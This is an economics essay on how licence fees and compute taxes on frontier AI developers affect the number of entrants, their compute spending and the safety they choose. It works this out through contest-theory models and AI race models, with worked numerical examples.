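# Licence Fees and Compute Taxes in the AI Race: Effects on Entry, Speed and Safety

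## The two charges and the two decisions they affect

A licence fee and a compute tax are two charges a government could place on developers of frontier AI, the companies and state projects that could train the most capable models and compete to lead. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop AI. Under a licence fee, a developer pays a fixed sum to take part in frontier development, however much compute it uses. Under a compute tax, it pays for each unit of training compute. In the simplest account, the fee affects the decision whether to take part, and so the number of developers (the entry margin), while the tax affects how much compute each participant puts into speed (the intensity margin). Neither charge depends on how careful a developer is, so any effect on safety must come through the choices developers make in response.

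### Why a race can lower safety

A developer in the lead expects a gain that the others will not get, which economists call the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes where this gain comes from. An early product attracts users, whose data improves the model. A developer with a better model in-house can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have fitted their work around one system find it costly to switch. A developer that uses time and chips to prevent accidents has less of both for taking the lead.

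The opposing consideration is the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of a very capable system. Most of that harm would fall on people other than the developer. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm bears only the portion that reaches it as legal liability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result without liability. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own stake when it decides how fast to go. Gan calls the potential loss to the other labs the hazard externality, an externality being a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it.

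Suppose, with invented figures, that buying more compute would add $100 million to a developer's expected profit and $1 billion to the expected harm from a disaster, of which $50 million would fall on the developer. The developer expects to gain $50 million overall, so it buys the compute. Society as a whole is worse off by $900 million or more, since some of the $100 million may be money that would otherwise have gone to a rival.

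People inside the industry describe the pressure in similar terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' explanation that a company that slowed by itself would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The comparison is slightly loose because a developer's preferred speed can depend on its rivals' speed.

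Dropping out does not protect a firm from catastrophe either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

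In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it, as companies copy each other's safety practices to win over recruits and customers. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This is an interested party's recollection, not a measurement, but it is relevant to any charge that reduces the number of developers, because when a careful developer leaves, the others lose its example.

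### Three decisions that depend on each other

A developer decides whether to enter, how much compute to buy, and how much of its resources to devote to preventing a disaster, which is its chosen safety. In Gan's model, labs use the same chips for serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, and split their compute among the three. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) leaves out customers. Its developers buy compute at a price per unit and divide it between performance and safety.

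Chosen safety can mean either the share of a developer's compute that goes to safety or the amount, and one can rise while the other falls. If a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety, then cuts back to 50 units and uses 4 of them for safety, the share rises from 5 to 8 percent but the amount falls from 5 units to 4.

The three decisions are linked because each one changes what the others are worth. Joining is worth less when there are many rivals and they buy a lot of compute. The gain from another unit of compute depends on how many rivals there are to overtake. A developer that takes more care loses ground in the race, and how much that matters depends on how many rivals it has and how hard they are racing. A more capable model may also take more work to make equally safe, a technical link that Jensen and colleagues build into their equations. A charge on one decision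 will therefore usually affect all three.

### Two bills

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported $141 million and $216 million respectively for twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Denain and Wu assumed that renting an AI chip (a GPU) costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

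Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2, and a small developer uses 100 million GPU-hours a year while a large one uses 2.5 billion. The government could charge each developer a licence fee of $130 million or tax compute at 10 cents per GPU-hour. If neither developer changes its plans, either charge would raise $260 million.

| Developer | Charge | Amount owed | Compute plus charge | Average cost per GPU-hour | Marginal cost per GPU-hour |
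|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | $0 | $200 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Small | Licence fee | $130 million | $330 million | $3.30 | $2.00 |
| Small | Compute tax | $10 million | $210 million | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| Large | None | $0 | $5,000 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Large | Licence fee | $130 million | $5,130 million | $2.05 | $2.00 |
| Large | Compute tax | $250 million | $5,250 million | $2.10 | $2.10 |

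Average cost is the total bill divided by the hours, and marginal cost is what one more hour adds to the bill. The fee raises the small developer's average cost by 65 percent and the large developer's by under 3 percent, but leaves both marginal costs at $2. The tax raises every figure in the last two columns by 5 percent.

The marginal cost determines how much compute a participating developer buys. Once it has paid the $130 million fee, it cannot get the money back by training less, so it compares what the next hour of compute would bring in with the $2 that hour costs, just as it would have done without the fee. This assumes that the developer can raise money for any compute worth buying. A developer with a fixed budget, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, would have $130 million less to divide between speed and safety.

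The size of a tax bill also depends on which compute is taxed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a charge on the number of FLOPs, the elementary arithmetic operations a chip performs, that each company uses. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other work. The table assumes a tax on all of the large developer's research and development compute, which produces a bill of $250 million. Taxing only final runs would cut that to roughly $25 million.

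Spending on compute is also growing quickly. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on training in 2025 at $4.1 billion. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the large developer in the table quadrupled its hours, its tax bill would reach $1 billion, but its licence fee would still be $130 million. Some fees apply only above a set amount of compute, so the total bill jumps at that threshold (a notch).

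### How a fee changes behaviour through the number of rivals

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing its own choice alone. It may be an outcome that nobody likes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to the maximum. They can end up in a racing equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

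When the number of developers isn't fixed, economists often assume free entry, meaning that developers join until one more would expect a loss. Suppose all developers are like the small one in the table, and each expects, after paying for its compute, a profit of $400 million if three take part, $200 million if four do and $50 million if five do. With six, each expects to lose $20 million, so five enter. With the $130 million fee, a fifth developer would expect to lose $80 million, so only four enter.

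The next GPU-hour still costs those four developers $2, but each faces three rivals instead of four. This changes a developer's odds of winning, how much it gains from buying more compute and how much it loses by stopping for a safety check. Whether it also makes a developer more careful is a question for contest theory, the formal study of competitions in which each party spends money to raise its chance of winning a prize and cannot recover that money if it loses.

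The tax also affects the decision to enter. At 10 cents an hour, it costs each of the five developers $10 million, which leaves the fifth with $40 million, so it has reason to stay. At 60 cents, the tax would cost $60 million, and the fifth developer would drop out unless it cut its compute. So it is only a first approximation to say that the fee affects entry and the tax affects intensity. Free entry is also an assumption, and Jensen and colleagues instead fix the number of players in their model.

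Real developers differ, and it matters which ones leave the race. A flat fee burdens small developers most, whether they are careful or reckless.

### Charges that correct a harm

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, makes a party pay for the harm it imposes on others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper about automation, gives the textbook definition of a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, which is the harm to others from one more unit. In the earlier example, the developer ignored $950 million of expected harm. If it had to pay that amount in tax on the extra block of compute, it would weigh a gain of $100 million against the full $1 billion and decide against using it.

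The 10 cents in the table has no such basis. To set a corrective rate, a government would need to estimate the expected harm from a GPU-hour, which depends on how the developer uses it. A uniform compute tax charges the same for an hour of safety research as for an hour spent on speed.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives two other reasons to tax AI: to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. Either charge could do both without making any developer more careful.

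### Three outcomes that can move apart

A charge may change when advanced AI arrives, how safe each developer is and the total risk of disaster, but these changes won't necessarily all be for the better.

Developing stronger AI systems later can help safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In Gan's model, danger comes partly from training a stronger system and partly from each month a dangerous one is in use, so slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability but also adds months of exposure at every level.

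Delay can also make risk look lower than it is. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone reaches advanced AI by 2030, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do, the risk of disaster from advanced AI by 2030 is 5 percent. If a charge slows everyone down and cuts the chance of arrival by 2030 to 25 percent, that risk halves to 2.5 percent. But the conditional disaster risk, the probability of disaster given that advanced AI is reached, is still 10 percent, so the world faces the same risk later.

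Total risk can rise even if each developer becomes safer, because several developers may each be able to cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider two ways of calculating total risk. In the first, each developer has an independent risk of causing a disaster, and the world is safe only if all of them avoid one. In the second, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

In a hypothetical race, five developers each carry a 5 percent risk, and a charge removes one of them and leaves the other four slightly less careful, at 5.5 percent each. If every developer poses a separate risk, the total risk falls from 22.6 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) to 20.3 percent (1 − 0.945⁴). If only the winner's risk matters, the total rises from 5 to 5.5 percent.

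### The question

Does a licence fee or a compute tax do more to raise the safety developers choose when they are free to decide whether to enter, how much compute to buy and how much care to take? The comparison needs charges of similar size, since a large enough version of either could drive out every developer. The table matched them by revenue, but one could also match them by how long they delay arrival. A charge can make each developer safer while total risk rises, or the reverse, so an answer has to include the effects on both chosen safety and conditional disaster risk.

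## What contest theory says about entry, compute and safety

The standard model in contest theory comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute that developers buy.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms whose advances create a shared risk of disaster, uses Tullock's formula in its leading example. The formula also fits older models of patent races, in which each firm's discovery arrives at a random time and investing more tends to bring it sooner. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that a firm's chance of being first then follows Tullock's formula, and *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that patent races and Tullock contests are strategically equivalent if firms value a later prize as much as an earlier one.

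The numerical examples below are original calculations, not results from published papers. Their units are arbitrary, so the direction and relative size of the effects matter more than the levels.

### A race between identical developers

Suppose n identical developers compete for a prize worth V. Compute costs c per unit, and a tax adds t. Each developer that takes part also pays an entry cost K, for things like assembling a research team, and a licence fee F. If a developer buys x units of compute and all developers together buy X, its expected profit is

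V × x/X − (c + t)x − K − F.

Each extra unit of compute improves a developer's odds by less than the one before. The developer keeps buying until the gain from one more unit, V(X − x)/X², has fallen to the price, c + t. Because the developers are identical, they all buy the same amount, so X = nx and

x = (n − 1)V / (n²(c + t)).

Multiplying by the price shows that each developer spends (n − 1)V/n² on compute and tax, whatever the tax rate. Each developer expects to win V/n, so its expected profit before fixed costs is V/n². Cornes and Hartley (2002) derive the same profit in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*.

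The tax therefore leaves entry unchanged. In the earlier example of five developers, a tax of 60 cents per GPU-hour would drive out the fifth if it didn't cut its compute. In a Tullock contest, all five cut their compute by the same proportion, so their odds of winning don't change. Each developer spends the same total as before, but part of it now goes to the government.

The fee, by contrast, affects who joins but does not appear in the formula for x. Under free entry, developers join as long as V/n² is at least K + F.

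Take V = 100, c = 1 and K = 2. With seven developers, each has 100/49, or 2.04, to cover its entry cost of 2. An eighth would reduce that to 1.56, which is less than the entry cost, so seven enter. The table compares a fee of 3 with a tax that reduces total compute to the same level.

| Charge | Developers | Compute each | Total compute | Revenue | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12.2 | 85.7 | 0 | 0.04 |
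| Licence fee of 3 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Compute tax of 14.3% | 7 | 10.7 | 75 | 10.7 | 0.04 |

The two charges result in the same total compute and raise similar amounts of money. But the fee leads each remaining developer to use 53 percent more compute than before, while the tax leads each to use 12.5 percent less. If the danger comes mainly from the largest single project, the fee makes it worse, even though total compute falls.

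A fee is also a blunt way to reduce total compute. In this example, it removes three of the seven developers but cuts total compute by only an eighth, because the remaining four replace most of what the others would have used. Cutting the total from 85.7 to 50 would take a fee large enough to leave only two developers. Because the number of developers must be whole, compute falls in steps as the fee rises, and any fee above 2 and up to 4.25 leaves four developers.

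Cornes and Hartley point out that entry costs are part of the total spent on a contest. In their model, a fee just under a quarter of the prize leaves two contestants, who together spend half the prize competing and nearly all the other half on entry fees. A small number of developers is therefore not evidence that they are making large profits.

How much a fee reduces the number of entrants depends on how strongly compute affects the odds of winning. Cornes and Hartley also consider contests with diminishing returns. If the odds depend on the square root of each developer's compute, having slightly more compute than rivals gives less of an advantage, so everyone spends less on the race and there is room for more entrants. With the same V, c and K, 25 developers enter. A fee of 3 cuts that to ten but reduces total compute only from 48 to 45. The tax still doesn't affect how many developers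 enter.

These calculations also assume that developers can coordinate on who enters. Cornes and Hartley have them decide in sequence, each seeing what the earlier ones did. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, instead let each potential contestant enter with some probability, chosen so that entrants expect to break even. The number of entrants then varies by chance, so a licence fee would lower the expected number of developers without guaranteeing any particular number. Sometimes so many would enter that they lost money on average.

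### Adding a choice of safety

Now suppose each developer devotes a share s of its compute to safety and the rest to speed. A developer's chance of winning depends on its share of all the speed compute. The winner collects the prize only if its system is safe, which happens with probability √s. A winner that devoted a quarter of its compute to safety would therefore have a 50 percent chance of having a safe system.

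*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar rule in a game about AI development. The company that makes the most progress wins the prize but may then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. Companies that finish behind never face that risk. The rule leaves out disasters that harm developers who lost or never took part. Some of the AI race models in the next section include such disasters.

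With safety included, a developer's expected profit is

V × √s × (its speed compute / everyone's speed compute) − (c + t)x − K − F.

A larger safety share makes the prize more likely to survive and less likely to be won. At the best choice, a small increase in s raises the first probability by the same proportion as it lowers the second. When all developers choose alike, that condition is

0.5/s = (1 − 1/n)/(1 − s),

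and rearranging gives

s = 0.5/(1.5 − 1/n).

The number of developers appears in this formula because it determines how much a developer gains from speed. With two developers, 1 percent more speed compute raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent of its current level. With five, the increase is about 0.8 percent. A developer with many rivals holds a small part of the total speed compute, so adding to its own hardly changes the total it competes against. The benefit of safety does not depend on the number of rivals, so as the field grows, speed becomes relatively more valuable and the safety share falls.

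The price of compute does not appear in the formula. A tax raises that price by the same amount whether the developer uses the compute for speed or safety, so it gives the developer no reason to move compute from one to the other.

Each developer buys √s times as much compute as before, because a prize that might be lost is worth less. Its profit before fixed costs is V√s/n². With the same V, c and K, five developers enter instead of seven.

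| Charge | Developers | Safety share | Chance the winner is safe | Compute each | Total compute | Total safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 38.5% | 62.0% | 9.9 | 49.6 | 19.1 |
| Licence fee of 3 | 3 | 42.9% | 65.5% | 14.5 | 43.6 | 18.7 |
| Compute tax of 13.7% | 5 | 38.5% | 62.0% | 8.7 | 43.6 | 16.8 |

The fee lowers the conditional disaster risk from 38.0 to 34.5 percent. The tax leaves it at 38.0 percent, whatever its rate. Matching the two charges by revenue instead of compute would require a higher tax, about 22 percent, but this would still not lower the risk.

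The fee slightly reduces the total amount of safety work, from 19.1 to 18.7 units, but raises the amount per developer from 3.8 to 6.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one developer's safety research helps the others. If developers shared their research fully, the total would matter more than the amount per developer, and the fee would have achieved little.

If every developer could cause a disaster, not just the winner, the fee would look much better. With the choices in the table, the chance that all their systems are safe would be 9 percent with five developers and 28 percent with three. Most of that difference comes from having fewer developers whose systems could be unsafe.

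Removing a developer improves safety most when few remain. Going from ten developers to five raises the chance of a safe winner by 2.3 percentage points, while going from three to two raises it by 5.2 points. With ten developers, each would devote 35.7 percent of its compute to safety, and the share would not fall below a third however many there were. A fee of between about 5.3 and 15.7 would leave two developers. Above that, only one would enter, and the model stops being informative, because a developer without rivals could win with a token amount of speed compute and devote almost all the rest to safety.

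The size of the effect also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner's chance of being safe is √s, where s is the share of its compute devoted to safety. Under that assumption, safety takes a lot of compute and disaster is very likely. With the twentieth root of s instead, even a small safety share gives good odds. Six developers then enter, each devoting 5.7 percent of its compute to safety, and the fee cuts them to four, with a share of 6.3 percent. The chance that the winner is safe rises only from 86.6 to 87.1 percent. The fee still does more for safety than the tax, but the benefit is under half a percentage point.

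### What makes the tax neutral for safety

The result relies on the assumption that a developer's safety depends only on the ratio of its safety compute to its speed compute, so halving both leaves it exactly as safe as before. This is reasonable if a smaller system needs proportionally less safety work, but less so if some tasks, such as testing a model for a particular dangerous ability, take a fixed amount of compute.

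Suppose the chance that a developer's system is safe is a/(a + 1), where a is the amount of compute the developer uses for safety. Four units would give an 80 percent chance and nine would give 90 percent. With V, c and K as before, three developers enter, and the winner's system has an 82.7 percent chance of being safe. A licence fee of 3 leaves two developers and raises the chance to 85.9 percent. A 26 percent compute tax cuts total compute by as much as the fee does, but all three developers stay. The chance falls to 80.6 percent because the tax makes safety compute more expensive and developers buy less of it.

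If larger systems are harder to make safe, however, a tax that shrinks every project could instead improve safety, and a fee that leaves fewer but bigger projects could reduce it. Gan mentions an AI race model in which the safety threshold rises as firms advance, and the next section discusses this possibility.

Neutrality also requires taxing speed and safety compute at the same rate. If the government exempted safety compute, speed would become relatively more expensive and developers would choose a larger safety share. But officials would have to tell the two apart, and developers would have a reason to call as much of their work as possible safety research.

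The prize must also stay the same. In the model, developers compete for 100 units whether the race is fast or slow. If a tax delayed the winner long enough to make the prize less valuable, taking part would be less profitable, and some developers might leave.

### Where the tax starts to affect entry

A compute tax does not affect entry because developers can buy less compute as the price rises. But some may be unable to, since training a competitive frontier model may take a minimum amount of compute, below which a developer has no chance of winning. Cornes and Hartley mention earlier work on contests that require a minimum input from every participant.

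This example uses the model in which safety depends on proportions, and assumes that a developer needs at least 9.5 units of compute to compete. Without a charge, five developers enter and use 9.9 units each, so the minimum makes no difference. With the 13.7 percent tax, each would like to cut back to 8.7 units but can't go below 9.5. If all five stayed, each would expect to lose 0.4, so only four remain, using 10.4 units each. The safety share rises from 38.5 to 40 percent, but only because the tax acts as a charge on entry.

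A stock of chips can also make a compute tax act like a licence fee. A developer that has already bought its chips or signed a long lease, and has no better use for them, may keep training at the same scale after the tax comes in. Its tax bill is then a fixed sum until it buys more chips.

Fixed budgets, like those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, cause a different problem. Suppose each developer has only 8 units of money left for compute and charges after paying its entry cost of 2. Six developers enter, each spends its whole budget, and total compute is 48.

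With a fee of 3, all six developers now stay, because each was going to spend its 8 units anyway. Each pays 3 to the government and spends 5 on compute, so total compute falls to 30, while the safety share stays at 37.5 percent. A compute tax of 60 percent gives the same result, with six developers buying 5 units of compute each, the same safety share and the same revenue of 18. When every developer's budget is limited in this way, the fee loses its advantage for safety because it no longer reduces the number of rivals. A larger fee could still drive developers out, but the effects of charging for entry and charging for intensity now differ much less.

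### When developers have different costs

Developers may pay different amounts for effective compute, because some design their own chips, have cheaper electricity or get more out of each chip. In that case, some may enter the race only after others have been taxed.

Suppose, leaving safety aside, that three developers have costs of 1, 1 and 2 per unit. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), when three contestants have equal prizes, one stays out if its unit cost is more than the other two's combined. Here the third developer's cost exactly equals the other two's combined, and it still buys nothing. The general solution in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the same answer. The two lower-cost developers buy 25 units each and have equal chances of winning.

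A tax of 0.5 per unit raises the developers' costs to 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The third developer's cost is now less than the other two's combined, so it can compete, with a 9 percent chance of winning. It expects a profit of 0.83 before fixed costs and will enter if its entry cost is lower than that. Total compute falls from 50 to 36.4 units, but it would have fallen to 33.3 if the third developer had stayed out.

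The tax encourages entry because it adds the same amount to every developer's unit cost. Before the tax, the third developer paid twice as much per unit as its rivals, and with the tax it pays 1.67 times as much. A tax set as a percentage of each developer's spending would leave the ratio at two to one, and the third developer would stay out. A charge per GPU-hour or per FLOP therefore risks drawing in a higher-cost developer that a percentage tax would not.

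A compute tax can make the outcome less safe by drawing in a weaker developer. In the model with safety, a developer with a chance p of winning devotes a share 0.5/(1.5 − p) of its compute to safety. A developer with poor odds devotes less because it needs speed more. Suppose three developers have compute costs of 1, 1 and 2.2. Without a tax, the third stays out and the other two each devote half their compute to safety, which gives a 70.7 percent chance that the winner is safe. With a tax of 0.5, the third developer enters if its entry cost is below about 0.4. It has an 8.5 percent chance of winning and devotes 35 percent of its compute to safety. Its rivals cut their share to 48 percent, and the chance of a safe winner falls to 68.4 percent.

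These movements are small, and they require an entry cost that is tiny compared with the prize, which frontier AI probably doesn't have. But the example shows that a compute tax can reduce safety in this kind of race.

### Do more rivals make each developer race harder?

In the Tullock model, each developer buys more compute when it has fewer rivals. Economists who study patent races have disagreed for decades about whether having fewer rivals makes a firm spend more on research. The answer depends on when firms pay for that research.

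*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays for all its research at the start. The payment determines how likely the firm is to make the discovery in any month, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. As more firms join, each is less likely to recover its outlay, so each invests less. The first discovery still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower investment per firm.

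Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost that stops as soon as anyone makes the discovery. With this change, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. A firm with no rivals will get the reward eventually, so hurrying only saves it time, whereas a firm with many rivals may lose the reward altogether if it goes slowly. Going fast also risks less money when there are many rivals, because the race, and the firm's spending, will probably end soon.

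The timing of payments affects how firms respond when a licence fee reduces their number from four to two. Suppose that firms are patient and that a firm's monthly chance of success is proportional to the square root of its spending. Under Loury's assumption, each remaining firm invests a third more, and the expected wait for the first discovery rises by 73 percent. Under Lee and Wilde's assumption, each remaining firm cuts its rate of spending by about 40 percent, and the expected wait rises by 157 percent. Each firm still spends more in total in the second case because the race lasts so much longer.

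AI developers buy chips and build data centres, which looks more like Loury's up-front payment, but they also rent compute by the hour, which looks more like Lee and Wilde's running cost. In both models, a fee that reduces the number of developers would delay the first discovery, but whether each remaining developer would race harder depends on the model. Neither model has firms choose how careful to be.

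Gilbert (2006) surveys research on competition and innovation in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concludes that theory offers no prediction that holds across different markets and technologies. Several of the models surveyed bear on which developers a fee removes. In some patent races, firms build up experience, and a firm that falls far enough behind cannot catch the leader. New competitors that start well behind do not affect the leader's pace in these races, so removing them with a fee would not affect it either. In other models, the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and slows down, while the laggard spends more to catch up.

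Gilbert also warns against inferring the answer from industry data. The number of firms and the amount of research depend on each other and on conditions such as the cost of getting started. A finding that industries with fewer firms do more research per firm therefore wouldn't show what would happen if a government reduced the number of firms in an industry.

The order of moves also affects total spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* studies contestants who act one after another and can see what earlier ones have spent. With five to ten such contestants, total spending nearly equals the value of the prize, a level that would take a very large number of contestants if they all chose at the same time. AI developers often announce large computing projects in advance, so a fee that left five or six developers in the race might reduce total compute by less than the simple Tullock calculation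 suggests.

### Entry fees in tournament design

Economists have also studied entry fees from the point of view of a contest organiser who wants the best possible result. In a research tournament, for example, a sponsor offers a prize for the best solution to a problem. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, finds that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows. Ghosh and McAfee (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, describe Taylor's paper and a 1999 paper by Fullerton and McAfee as showing, in different settings, that free entry brings in too many contestants.

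This supports the Tullock result that a fee makes each remaining contestant try harder. A tournament sponsor benefits from the extra effort, but a government worried about AI benefits only if enough of it goes into safety, and the tournament papers do not distinguish effort on speed from effort on safety.

The effect of a fee also depends on how the revenue is used. Ghosh and McAfee find that a small entry fee can improve the quality of the best entry if the organiser adds the money to the winner's prize. In the first Tullock example, a licence fee of 3 cut total compute from 85.7 to 75. If the government added the 12 units of revenue to the winner's prize, four developers would still enter, but they would compete for 112 instead of 100. Total compute would rise to 84, almost as high as with no fee. A government that returned the revenue as a large contract for the leading developer would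 therefore undo most of the slowdown.

Other work on selecting contestants gives conflicting results. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study an organiser who ranks contestants by ability and admits only the best. To maximise the highest individual effort, the organiser should admit two contestants and give the winner the whole prize. To maximise total effort, it should admit more, though never more than about 32 percent of a large pool. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) finds instead that admitting only the strongest discourages effort, because those admitted know their rivals are strong too. In that model, the best policy is to admit everyone.

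Fees and shortlists both reduce the number of contestants, but they may leave different ones in the race. A flat licence fee tends to select developers that expect large profits, and these may well be the most capable. If so, the disagreement between these two papers matters for AI, because it is about how hard strong contestants compete when they know they face only each other.

Contestants can also respond by raising or lowering their standards. *Search Contests* (2026) models players who search for ideas until they find one good enough to enter. If searching is free, adding enough players makes each of them more selective. If searching is costly, adding players eventually makes each settle for less, because the chance of winning becomes too small to justify a long search. A fee that reduced the number of players could therefore raise or lower their standards, depending on how many players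 there were and the cost of searching.

The timing of a fee may matter as much as its size. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, distinguishes a fee paid before contestants start work from one they pay only if they submit the result. An entry fee can reduce the number of contestants and lead those who remain to make more effort. In Whitmeyer's model, where contestants choose how much risk to take, a submission fee makes them gamble more, because a mediocre result is no longer worth submitting. They end up with either nothing or something better than they would otherwise have aimed for. A licence fee due before training begins resembles an entry fee, while one due only when a developer releases a finished model would be closer to a submission fee and could encourage riskier bets during development.

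## How AI race models treat the number of developers and the price of compute

AI race models add a possible disaster to the contest, and in many of them it harms the losers as well as the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example that much later work builds on. It began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The team with the highest score wins, and a team can raise its score by cutting safety, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

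The teams also differ in enmity, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Teams in this model don't buy anything, so it can be used to study entry but not a compute tax.

### When more expensive compute improves safety

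Jensen and colleagues added a price for compute. Each developer pays r per unit and uses an amount Xₚ to improve its system's performance and an amount Xₛ to make the system safe. Performance p and safety s follow two equations:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each task. Using 1 percent more compute for performance raises p by about β percent, and using 1 percent more for safety raises s by about α percent. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1 percent, s falls by about θ percent, so a negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier.

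In these equations, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, whereas in the earlier contest it was a share of compute. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s), or 80 percent.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance. If nobody causes a disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, every developer loses d. When each developer can cause a disaster separately, its expected payoff is

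σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ),

where σ is the probability that none of them does.

When compute becomes more expensive, identical developers buy less of it for both safety and capability. Using less for safety makes their systems more dangerous, but the systems are also less capable, which makes them easier to keep safe if θ is positive. If a developer halves both amounts, the first effect divides s by 2^α and the second multiplies it by 2^(θβ), so safety improves only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the same condition when developers can also change how they split their compute.

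If α and β are both 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves the compute it uses for each. Its chance falls to 73.9 percent if θ is 0, stays at 80 percent if θ is 1, and rises to 85.0 percent if θ is 2. The contest in which a compute tax had no effect on safety is the case where θ equals α/β, because only the ratio of safety compute to speed compute then matters.

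Jensen and colleagues found this result numerically rather than proving it, because the equations were too complicated to solve by hand. A computer adjusted each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer wanted to change. They then checked the result at many combinations of values, using two developers.

Whether a compute tax helps therefore depends on θ, which the paper doesn't estimate. It cites experiments showing that performance follows a power law like the first equation, and more limited evidence that safety does too. It also mentions a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew. If α and β are about equal, the dividing line is near 1. But the difficulty of making a chatbot less offensive may be a poor guide to the difficulty of controlling a system that can do most of a researcher's job.

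The model also leaves out the compute used to serve customers, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes as a third use that competes with safety and frontier research. A taxed developer might drop its least profitable customers first, in which case speed and safety could both change less than the two-use model predicts.

### Charging some developers more than others

Jensen and colleagues also looked at what happens when developers pay different prices. Giving one developer a large enough discount makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rival effectively can't compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely, because the rival is still close enough to catch up and may cut safety to do so.

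A tax that only some developers pay gives the others a relative discount. If one country taxes its own developers, for example, the discount to foreign rivals may be large enough to intensify the race but too small to decide who wins.

When two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, giving a discount to the more worried one often improves safety less than giving the same discount to its rival. The less worried developer cuts safety when it falls behind, while the more worried one would have held back anyway.

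In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper on the website quevivasbien, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising for improving safety. Taxes or discounts that depend on what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

### Adding entry to the compute model

Jensen and colleagues note that their model does not let developers enter or leave the race, and suggest adding entry and exit as an extension. Later work varied the number of firms, but usually without a market price for compute. One can compare licence fees and compute taxes by solving the same equations for different numbers of developers.

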